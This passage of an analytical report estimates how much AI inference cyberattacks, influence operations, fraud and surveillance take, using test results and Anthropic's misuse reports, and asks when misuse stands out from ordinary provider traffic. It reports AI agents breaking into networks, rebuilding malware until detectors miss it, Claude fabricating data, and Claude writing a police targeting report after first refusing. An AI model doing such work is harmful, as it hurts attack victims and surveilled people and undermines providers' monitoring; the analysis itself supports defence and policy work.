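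AISI spent five months building a hardened cyber range, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time they tried. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

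In April 2026, the best model usually failed to take over a weakly defended network with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. In December, a better model typically took over a hardened network with 73 million. Successful attempts used about as many tokens as before, although the target was much harder. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra show a similar pattern. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successful runs cost much less at the same price per token.

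The Zero Energy figures may still be too low for a real company. Zorz lists AISI's caveats. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff responded to alerts, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But better agent software or a human guide could have reduced the tokens needed.

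We have no figure for how much inference a successful attack on the best-defended targets takes. Neither OpenAI model solved any of the challenges in Irregular's hardest group, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. More inference might change these results, or it might only make the failed attempts longer.

### Attacks on real organisations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented campaign. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, mostly using ordinary security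 tools that anyone can download.

Anthropic published no token count, but it says peak activity involved thousands of requests, with several arriving every second. If the group made 5,000 requests and the model processed 20,000 tokens for each, including earlier text it had to process again, the total would be 100 million tokens. If the group made five requests a second for a whole day, it would have made 432,000 requests and used 8.6 billion tokens.

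The upper bound is 86 times the lower one, mainly because nobody outside Anthropic knows how long the peak lasted. The upper bound covers only one day, but Anthropic mentions sessions that continued over several days.

The length of the work gives another estimate. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a company's systems. If five targets went through both stages and the other 25 only through the first, Claude would have worked for 40 to 150 hours in total.

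Agents in the tests above processed roughly 5 million tokens an hour on Zero Energy and 16 million in Heelan's hardest task. At those speeds, GTG-1002 would have used between 0.2 billion and 2.4 billion tokens. This range fits between the two bounds, but it assumes one agent per target. The group ran several agents at once, so its total could have been higher. Some of the work was also wasted, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that did not work, and the operators had to check its results.

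Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several more campaigns, again without token counts. Anthropic uses the name GTG-50014 for criminals it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. In one case, they went from a single stolen login credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

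A single agent using 5 to 16 million tokens an hour would use 15 to 48 million in the three-hour case and 170 to 540 million in the 34-hour case. The criminals did part of their work with agents running on AI keys stolen from their victims, so those tokens appeared on the victims' bills.

Large-scale work did not always require inference. One of these criminals downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an ordinary scanning program to search them for passwords and keys left in the code. If a language model had read even 10,000 tokens of each app, it would have processed 18 billion tokens. Claude can help somebody write and manage such a system using a tiny fraction of those tokens, and the system then runs on ordinary computers.

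The same choice arises with stolen data. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of material. Much of it was probably not text. A gigabyte of plain English text is about 250 million tokens, at four characters per token. If the group had stolen 200 gigabytes of text and had a model read all of it, that would have taken 50 billion tokens, far more than the break-ins took. If scripts did most of the sorting and the model read only 1% of the text, it would have taken 500 million tokens.

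Humans still chose every target, but agents also checked whether security products had detected GTG-20006's malicious software. If so, other agents changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected. A loop like this uses tokens for as long as defenders keep responding, so total token use depends partly on how good the defence is.

Anthropic notes that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in its report. Agents mainly reduced the effort each attack takes, so attackers now have reason to target victims that would once have been too much trouble.

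### A campaign of 30 billion tokens

The range results make it possible to estimate a larger campaign than GTG-1002's. Suppose that attackers choose 30 organisations, make ten attempts on each and use 100 million tokens per attempt:

30 targets × 10 attempts × 100 million tokens = 30 billion tokens

Ten attempts would be enough for most targets if they were like The Last Ones. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, as in the first Mythos Preview results, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they would not be against a real company, since one clumsy failure could alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed.

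The campaign would cost about $25,500 at $0.85 per million tokens, the price of AISI's runs with Opus, or $69,000 at $2.30 per million, which is what GPT-6.2 Astra cost on Zero Energy. A state or a successful extortion gang could easily pay either amount, though it would be a lot of money for a teenager.

Processing all 30 billion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP. One H100 running at a fifth of its peak speed would need about 8,300 hours, and 12 would need about a month. If 96% of the tokens came from a cache, one H100 would need about 330 hours, plus the time to compute attention. Google processes 30 billion tokens in about 25 seconds.

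Thirty billion tokens is probably too high for weakly defended targets. Attackers would stop attacking a target after their first success, which takes about 3.2 attempts on average if each has a 30% chance of succeeding, so the total would fall to roughly 10 billion. If every target were as easy to breach as Zero Energy was for GPT-6.2 Astra, 30 attempts of 73.1 million tokens each would be enough, for a total of 2.2 billion tokens and about $5,000.

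This estimate may be too low for well-defended targets. Real networks are often larger than AISI's test network, and attackers first have to find a way in. They may also want a model to read what they steal, and staying hidden for months takes more work. None of the published tests measures how many extra tokens an agent needs when a competent security team is trying to remove it from the network.

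### Continuous search for unknown flaws

Searching for undiscovered software flaws could use the most inference in total, because there is always more software to examine, while an intrusion ends when the attacker gets in or gives up.

Heelan expects that states and criminal groups will soon be limited by their token throughput, the number of tokens they can process over time, rather than by the number of hackers they employ. Heelan argues that a task can be industrialized in this way when an agent can search for solutions without human help and automatically check whether it has found one. Writing exploits meets both conditions, because the attacker can set up a copy of the target, let the agent try thousands of things, and run a simple test of whether the result works. As Heelan's challenges got harder, the agents kept finding solutions by using more tokens, and they reached the limit of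 the budget before the limit of the models' ability.

Heelan is less sure about moving through a live network, where a wrong step can reveal the attacker and end the operation, so an agent can't simply keep trying. Heelan suggests watching whether companies manage to automate the work of the engineers who keep large online services running, because that job also involves live systems and irreversible mistakes. Zero Energy has since shown that models can get through a hardened network on their own, but no defenders were present, so it did not test the risk of being caught.

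Much of the public information about large searches comes from defenders. UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens* describes a university team that used more than 10 billion tokens over two years while building a system to find and repair flaws automatically. A single agent running continuously at Zero Energy's pace would now use 10 billion tokens in less than three months. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up to help secure the world's most critical software with Mythos Preview. A defender's search may look just like an attacker's until someone decides whether to repair or exploit the flaws.

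Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who targeted about 50 organisations. The group also had agents look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, write exploits and test them on its own copies. This research continued while the operators were away. One part of the research, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

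One agent working day and night at 5 to 16 million tokens an hour would use 3.6 to 11.5 billion tokens in a month. If GTG-10007 found a dozen candidate flaws this way, each took 0.3 to 1 billion tokens, though some were probably not real flaws. Anthropic says the group often ran many agents in parallel. Ten agents would use 36 to 115 billion tokens a month, or $36,000 to $115,000 at a dollar per million tokens. The chip-hours in the table assume an H100 running at a fifth of its peak speed and a model with 100 billion active parameters. The last column leaves out attention.

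| Job | Tokens | Chip-hours | Chip-hours with 96% cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script from a chatbot, ten exchanges | 0.1 million | 0.03 | Little reuse in so short a conversation |
| Hardest QuickJS exploit, successful run only | 50 million | 14 | 0.6 |
| Taking over Zero Energy, typical run | 73 million | 20 | 0.8 |
| GTG-1002, estimated from hours of work | 0.2 to 2.4 billion | 56 to 670 | 2 to 27 |
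| Campaign against 30 targets | 30 billion | 8,300 | 330 |
| Ten agents searching for flaws for a month | 36 to 115 billion | 10,000 to 32,000 | 400 to 1,300 |

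## How much inference do influence operations, fraud and surveillance take?

A propaganda campaign aimed at millions of people usually takes less inference than hacking one company, because the model writes each post or article once, however many people see it. Token use grows quickly when a model has to talk with people one at a time, as in some frauds, or read what they write, as in mass surveillance.

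### Four campaigns on ten old chips

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) is the most direct test of how much computing such campaigns need. Puri, who works at RAND, rebuilt four campaigns from real cases and estimated what AI models would need to do the same work.

The first case was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets over two weeks to sway opinion on Britain's referendum on leaving the EU. The second was a 2015 fraud in which criminals posing as employees of the technology company Ubiquiti cost it more than $46 million through false requests for bank transfers. Puri assumed the model would send about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees. The third was DeepNude, a 2019 program that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, which blackmailers have used. Finally, Puri simulated a phone fraud with a cloned voice, where the software has to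 transcribe the victim's words, compose an answer and speak it within a second or two.

Puri ran open models for text, images and speech on a V100, an Nvidia data centre chip from 2017, and measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each kind of output took. The estimate for a campaign is then a simple division:

speed needed = work for all the texts, images and recordings ÷ time available

Many details of old cases are uncertain, so Puri repeated the calculation many times with random values. For the tweets, Puri assumed that models with 2 to 30 billion parameters wrote 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each over 15 to 30 days. Puri then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work the simulation left out, such as researching the victims, and divided the lower estimates by ten to allow for more efficient software.

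Ten V100 GPUs would have been enough for every campaign, even at the upper estimate. Puri says the ten GPUs would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

The simple rule for converting tokens to FLOP gives a similar result. The tweets come to between 2.5 and 10 million tokens, and the emails to between 0.25 and 12.5 million. Writing 10 million tokens with a 30-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 could do in 50 minutes at a fifth of its peak speed.

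Puri also asked whether a limit on computing could stop such campaigns without hindering ordinary users. The study estimates the computing for five legitimate jobs:

- recognising objects for a self-driving car for four hours
- predicting the structures of 559 proteins
- transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre
- screening a day's emails at a 1,000-person company for phishing
- training a recommendation engine

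Puri concludes that each needs more computing than any of the four campaigns.

That is too strong, because by the simple rule the tweets alone would take 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP, more than Puri's estimates for the call centre (10^13 to 10^14) and the email screening (10^14 to 10^15). The email estimate also contains an arithmetic error, since 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes 10 million tokens, not 800,000. The protein predictions, at 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and the recommendation engine, at 10^18 to 10^19, are better examples. Puri's practical conclusion still holds, because a limit low enough to stop the tweets would also stop a biology laboratory.

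A larger limitation is that the study covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that such models are good enough to carry out these campaigns. As some evidence that they are, Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as persuasive as many larger ones. Rand and Summerfield, with colleagues, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that extra training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better prompting by up to 27%. They expect these methods to matter more than larger models. Small models are also improving. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to score 35% on a set of standard tests fell about tenfold in a year.

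Compute limits would hardly slow the growth of an influence campaign. Producing a thousand times as many tweets as the simulated campaign would take at most 10 billion tokens, or about $5,600 of chip rent with a 100-billion-parameter model. Puri argues instead that even a small campaign can have a large impact, and that the simulated one matches the size of a real campaign thought to have influenced the referendum. This example is weak, because the study gives no evidence that the tweets changed any votes. Puri accepts that compute limits would help against mass surveillance and drone swarms, where more computing directly means more harm.

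### Fake news by the article

These simulations can be checked against real operations. Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations that used Claude, and gives the number of articles or posts for some of them.

LKM Company, a French advertising agency that sold political influence, ran GTG-54002. The operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and produced others by rewriting real journalism with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences.

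If each article took 5,000 tokens, including the instructions, the source article and the new text, the articles took about 45 million in total. That is less than GPT-6.2 Astra used in a typical run against AISI's hardened test network. One H100 could process them in about 12 hours, for $25. The agency also had more than 250 fake X accounts that commented on the articles. Anthropic does not say that Claude wrote the comments, but if it did, ten per article at 500 tokens each would only double the total.

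GTG-54006 was even smaller. One person in rural Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request invented stories favouring the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The batches totalled at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, so there were about 100 of them. At 10,000 tokens a batch, that is about a million tokens, which a single H100 could process in 17 minutes. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so each would have handled about 34,000 tokens on average.

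Some of the largest numbers in these operations count activity that needs no inference. A Turkish company that ran about 1,000 fake accounts in Malaysia (GTG-84005) used Claude Code to build the software that controlled them. The software could also produce artificial views, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Ordinary software can load a page a million times without a language model. For an operation like this, writing the code may well take more tokens than writing the propaganda.

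### A conversation for every target

A conversation costs more than an article because it serves only one person and the model rereads it before each reply.

In the persuasive conversations studied in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the AI's replies averaged 294 words, or about 390 tokens, and the median conversation had six turns, each a message and a reply. If the instructions are 1,000 tokens long and each message from the person is 40, a six-turn conversation takes about 15,000 tokens, counting the instructions and earlier messages again at each turn. Doubling the length to twelve turns would roughly triple the total, to about 46,000. A million six-turn conversations would take 15 billion tokens, while an article takes 5,000 even if a million people read it.

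The clearest real example is a dating-app fraud run by GTG-15001, an app studio in China. It built more than 20 apps that claimed every profile was a real person, but about three in four profiles were AI personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or almost two a second. If each message took 2,000 tokens, including the persona's instructions and some of the earlier conversation, the total would be 4.7 billion tokens. It would be 2.4 billion at 1,000 tokens a message and 11.8 billion at 5,000.

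The middle estimate is equivalent to running four H100s continuously for the two weeks, about 100 times the estimate for all of GTG-54002's articles. Yet each person received only about 94 messages on average, and renting the chips to generate those messages would cost the studio roughly ten cents.

In this fraud, unlike most propaganda, the number of tokens is closely tied to the harm. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more, so the fraud made more money when thousands of people kept talking. A fraud against a company's payments department needs only one successful message, so it can take a large sum with few tokens. The criminals in the Ubiquiti fraud took $46 million without any AI, and in Puri's simulation a model could have written all the emails with 12.5 million tokens or fewer.

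The number of tokens a conversational system processes also depends on its design. GTG-84006, an operation linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and then talk to the activist's contacts. At 100 tokens a post, reading them all once takes 840,000 tokens. Rereading them before each of 1,000 replies would take 840 million. Rereading a 5,000-token summary of the style instead would take 5 million, plus the 840,000 for the first reading. These figures exclude the conversations themselves.

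The chip-hours in the table use the same assumptions as those for cyberattacks, without caching.

| Operation | Volume | Tokens | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-54006 | 100 batches of 10,000 tokens | 1 million | 0.3 |
| Referendum tweets (Puri) | 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens | 2.5 to 10 million | 0.7 to 2.8 |
| Ubiquiti emails (Puri) | 2,500 to 25,000 emails of 100 to 500 tokens | 0.25 to 12.5 million | 0.1 to 3.5 |
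| GTG-54002 | 8,913 articles at 5,000 tokens | 45 million | 12 |
| GTG-15001, two weeks | 2.36 million messages at 2,000 tokens | 4.7 billion | 1,300 |
| Hypothetical persuasion campaign | 1 million conversations at 15,000 tokens | 15 billion | 4,200 |

### Pictures, voices and video

Image generators usually start with random noise and remove it in steps, so the computing they need depends on the size of the picture and the number of steps. This makes tokens a poor measure for images. Puri's DeepNude simulation used 75,000 to 150,000 images with 5 to 50 steps each.

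If an image takes five seconds on an H100, the larger number of images would take 208 hours and cost about $420. The same chip could process 5,000 tokens with the 100-billion-parameter model in five seconds, so an image takes about as much chip time as one of GTG-54002's articles. Generating 1,500 images for the Bangladeshi operation would take two hours, seven times as long as the text.

Video can take far more computing, since a minute at 24 frames a second contains 1,440 frames. If each frame took as much computing as a picture, a minute of video would take two chip-hours, as much as 7.2 million tokens of text. This is a rough guide, because video models generate frames together.

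The operators in Anthropic's report often produced video in ways that took less inference than generating it with AI. The Bangladeshi operation turned its stories into audio and video for livestreams, which may have needed little more than a synthetic voice over still pictures. The dating app operators used recorded clips instead of live video, and hired people for video calls because Claude could not make them.

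A phone call with a cloned voice uses few tokens but needs quick replies. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so producing 30 tokens in one second means reading 1,800 gigabytes. That is about twice what a V100 can read in a second, so a single call could occupy several old chips even though it involves little arithmetic. Large services avoid most of this memory traffic by generating tokens for many users each time they read the parameters, but a small gang making a few calls on its own chips can't do that.

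### Does more output change more minds?

Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content that stays within a single community on one platform) to six. GTG-54002 got a two despite its thousands of articles, because few real people engaged with them. A Kenyan operation that ordered political tweets in batches of 50 got a one.

The highest rating in the report, a four, went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to prepare material for a radio station, which already had listeners and broadcast the material every day. A daily radio script might take a few thousand tokens. Anthropic found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed the content.

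These ratings may understate what such operations could achieve, because Anthropic stopped several of them early. Anthropic also can't track content once it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on public sources and other companies' data to find out who saw the content.

Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive once it has someone's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

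Within a conversation, the amount of text did seem to matter. The AI replied almost instantly and wrote more than five times as many words per reply as the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

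The extra text takes very little inference, though, since a 294-word reply is about 320 tokens longer than a 55-word one. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign might therefore have to talk to people repeatedly to have a lasting effect.

People's time is much scarcer than tokens. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a million of them would take 233,000 hours of people's time but only about 4,200 hours on one H100. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and acknowledge that such long conversations would be hard to arrange without paying people.

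In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

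Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The eight weeks of chatbot use surely took more tokens, so the treatment that used more inference had much less effect. This is probably because the policy seldom came up, but a chatbot that raised it constantly might have made people suspicious. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that experiments with assigned conversations overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have a political argument.

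Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. AI has become very good at getting people to accept a message, but getting them to receive it still depends on access to an audience. This may explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of real-world persuasion to match the experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

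The absence of evidence is weak reassurance, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to measure. The dating apps also show that the problem of reaching people can be solved, since they attracted 25,000 people in two weeks by offering conversations that people wanted. Political campaigns are looking for willing listeners too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns experimenting with AI to exchange texts with voters, sometimes to persuade them. A covert campaign that did the same would use tokens in much the same way.

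### Reading everyone's messages

Surveillance differs from propaganda because the model has to read what people write, and every person watched adds more text. A government that wanted a language model to read all the messages of 100 million people would face a calculation like this one, in which all three numbers are assumptions:

100 million people × 50 messages a day × 50 tokens = 250 billion tokens a day

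This is more than twice the highest estimate for ten agents searching for software flaws for a month. With a 100-billion-parameter model, it would take 5 × 10^22 FLOP a day and keep about 2,900 H100s running continuously. The GPUs would draw about 2.9 megawatts and cost $139,000 a day to rent. Many governments could afford the yearly total of around $51 million, or about 50 cents per person watched.

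Caching would help with the instructions but little with the messages, because each message is new. If the model read 200 tokens of instructions with every message, the total would be five times as high. If messages were sent in batches of 25, the instructions would add only 16%. Anthropic links S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor, to a platform for profiling people in Iran and the Gulf. S2T apparently used batches, as the operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time.

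The choice of model makes a larger difference. A 7-billion-parameter model could process the same messages on about 200 H100s, and might be good enough to flag political content. A government could also filter the messages first with a keyword search or a very small classifier, and use the large model to process only the 1% selected. That would reduce the daily total to 2.5 billion tokens and the number of large-model chips to about 29, but it would miss people who avoided the keywords.

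A more thorough system would use much more compute, because it may have to process earlier messages to interpret a short one. If it processed 1,000 tokens of earlier conversation with each of the 5 billion daily messages, the total would be about 5 trillion tokens a day, which would take about 58,000 H100s without caching.

Phone calls would add to any of these totals. If the same 100 million people produced a billion minutes of calls a day, at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would contain about 200 billion tokens. Transcribing the calls with a speech recognition model would take additional compute.

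### Surveillance in practice

The documented cases are much smaller than this. The closest to mass surveillance is Lakana 360 (GTG-50027), a platform for Mali's state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, texts and voice calls, and can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards. A consultant used Claude to write the software and to remove a warrant requirement from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number.

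A language model would need more than 700 H100s to read everything on those networks, assuming 50 messages of 50 tokens per SIM card each day, or 62.5 billion tokens in total. But Lakana 360 writes dossiers only on numbers that an officer enters. One H100 could process a thousand dossiers of 50,000 tokens each, a total of 50 million tokens, in 14 hours. The rest of the system can store and search records with ordinary software. Models on the agency's own machines write the dossiers, so Anthropic could see the consultant's engineering work but not the surveillance. Banning the consultant did not shut the platform down.

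Other operations used AI to replace analysts. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets with Claude's help and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. At 50 tokens a tweet, reading them all would take 7.8 million tokens. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. In China, an apparent government contractor (GTG-14022) had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings about dissidents and other supposed threats. At 5,000 tokens an article, 30 articles a day would take 55 million tokens a year, slightly more than GTG-54002's fake news took.

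A Chinese office that collects intelligence on religious groups (GTG-14020) used more inference. Anthropic says the office produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once needed many teams of analysts. If it produced 3,000 and each took 50,000 tokens, it would have used 150 million tokens a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, and it looked for scandals and other sources of leverage over them.

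Surveillance can also focus intensively on a small number of people. Another operation (GTG-14010), which appeared to serve Chinese state security, extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to find people who might inform on Uyghur fighters in Syria. If 100 groups each produced 500 messages a day, at 50 tokens a message, reading them would take 2.5 million tokens a day. Claude then helped an operator who knew no Arabic approach possible informants in the local dialect, and translated their replies as they arrived. It also helped identify people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten.

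The case that may have used the fewest tokens was a report for the Chinese police on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude first refused to write it, but after further prompting produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements. Such a report might take 10,000 tokens. Anthropic does not say what happened to the ten people.

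## How large must misuse be to stand out from ordinary traffic?

The estimates so far range from 5,000 tokens for one good answer about a weapon to 5 trillion tokens a day for a government that reads 100 million people's messages in context. Google's services processed about 107 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, and only the largest of these estimates would clearly change a total that size. Misuse would make up a larger share of the traffic on a small service or a single account. But the biggest legitimate customers use more tokens in a day than a whole hacking campaign would.

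### How much ordinary traffic there is

Google's chief executive said in his May speech, *I/O 2026*, that the company was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces" (Pichai, 2026). He did not list the surfaces, but Google's AI products include search summaries, with more than 2.5 billion monthly users, and the Gemini chatbot, with more than 900 million. Thompson (2026), who compiles token figures for the whole industry, takes "processed" to mean input and output together. He estimates that about three-quarters of an earlier Google total was input, probably because search and email summaries use much more input than output.

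Pichai also did not say whether the total includes text that a server reuses from a cache. The misuse estimates count it in full. If Google's total excludes it, the misuse estimates should too for a fair comparison, and a coding agent's share of traffic could then be as little as one twenty-fifth of the figures below.

Google also gives a narrower figure for its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) defines this as use of Google's own models "via direct API use by our customers", so it excludes Search and the Gemini app. In May the API handled 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of Google's total. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October it handled nearly 32 billion a minute, or 46 trillion a day.

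The technology news site The Stack reports that OpenAI's APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute at the end of March 2026, or about 22 trillion a day. That figure probably leaves out ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users, so OpenAI's total should be much higher.

Thompson had no published totals for Anthropic or xAI, so the estimates for them divide each company's revenue by an average price per token, which tends to miss free and subsidised use. Thompson also lists 140 trillion tokens a day for the whole of China in March 2026, more than Google's total two months later, but warns that the Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones. The largest Chinese service, ByteDance's Doubao, generated almost 16 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025. If it processed three input tokens for each one it generated, as Thompson usually assumes, its total was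 about 63 trillion a day.

Smaller providers handle far less. In mid-2025, Google was processing 32.7 trillion tokens a day, 16 times the volume of Together, which serves open-weight models, according to the investor Tunguz in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* Together was therefore processing about 2 trillion a day. Its volume has probably grown since, but 2 trillion is a reasonable figure for a small provider.

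### The heaviest legitimate users

Some customers use as much inference as a small provider supplies. In May, Pichai said the top companies were using about 1 trillion tokens a day. Google's own staff were using more than 3 trillion a day through its AI developer tools, six times as much as in March.

In remarks for the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai said that nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in the past year, and that more than 2,000 enterprises had each used over 100 billion. Tunguz reports that Microsoft expected more than 250 of its customers to pass 1 trillion tokens in a year. The 30-billion-token campaign against 30 organisations would use less than a third of the 100 billion tokens that each of Google's 2,000 enterprises exceeded.

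Meta is the best-known example of heavy use. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) cites a report by The Information, about an internal leaderboard, for the figure of 60 trillion tokens a month for Meta's staff. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts the total at 60.2 trillion in 30 days, which is about 2 trillion a day, or 24 million a day per employee. The top user used 281 billion tokens in that period, more than 9 billion a day.

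Thompson lists these as Claude tokens, which is probably a misunderstanding. The leaderboard was called "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's model, but The Pragmatic Engineer writes only of "AI tokens". Users could win the title "Model Connoisseur", according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, which suggests that the count covered several models. The total comes from The Information's reporting. Meta told Fortune that the employee had chosen to take the leaderboard down, and the statement Munis quotes neither confirms nor disputes the numbers.

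Some of this use had little purpose. The Decoder reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their scores, and developers told The Pragmatic Engineer that people near the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. Anyone looking for misuse by volume would also have to rule out this kind of use, because an agent left running all night to raise a score uses tokens much as an agent searching for software flaws does.

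Three people sharing an OpenAI account used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, a figure widely attributed to one OpenAI employee. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* explains that Peter Steinberger, who joined OpenAI in February 2026, posted the account's usage page. The three ran about 100 copies of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to maintain the open-source program OpenClaw. The agents reviewed proposed changes, looked for security weaknesses and wrote fixes. They made 7.6 million requests, or about 253,000 a day, and processed 20 billion tokens a day.

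OpenAI's other figures for its heaviest users are hard to reconcile with this one. Munis reports that the company's top user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that in June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the "token leader" at the company used about 100 billion a month and someone outside it used even more. Altman may have meant a typical month, or may have left out shared accounts like Steinberger's. On any of these figures, one or a few people can legitimately use more in a month than the 30-billion-token campaign would.

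### When misuse would change a total

Whether extra traffic is noticeable depends on how much the total varies anyway. Let T be the expected traffic in a day. Let s be the standard deviation, the typical size of the difference between actual and expected traffic, as a fraction of T. If a provider investigates only when traffic is k standard deviations above what it expected, misuse becomes visible when:

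extra tokens per day > k × s × T

A higher k means fewer false alarms. If the variation follows a bell curve, ordinary traffic exceeds its expected level by more than two standard deviations on about eight days a year, and by more than three on about one day in two years. With k = 3, s = 1% and Google's 107 trillion tokens a day, the threshold is 3.2 trillion tokens a day. A campaign of exactly that size would trigger the alarm on only half its days, because on the others ordinary traffic would be below its expected level.

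The 1% is an assumption. Google announces a total only every few months, so nobody outside the company can measure how much the total varies from day to day. The provider would also have to correct for weekends, holidays and growth before calculating s, and any mistake in those corrections would make s larger. The table gives the threshold for three values of s, all with k = 3.

| Service | Traffic per day | s = 0.1% | s = 1% | s = 5% |
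|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services (May 2026) | 107 trillion | 320 billion | 3.2 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Google, API only (October 2026) | 46 trillion | 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6.9 trillion |
| OpenAI, API only (March 2026) | 22 trillion | 65 billion | 650 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Small provider | 2 trillion | 6 billion | 60 billion | 300 billion |

Misuse should be easier to see at a small provider, but a small provider's traffic probably varies more, because one large customer can shift the total. If s is 5%, the small provider's threshold is 300 billion tokens a day, almost as high as Google's would be if Google's traffic were very steady.

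Solving the formula for daily traffic gives the largest service in which a given campaign would be visible. If attackers used all 30 billion tokens in one day, the campaign would be visible at s = 1% only in a service that processes less than 1 trillion tokens a day. If they spread it over a month, at 1 billion tokens a day, the limit would fall to 33 billion a day, not much more than Steinberger's team used.

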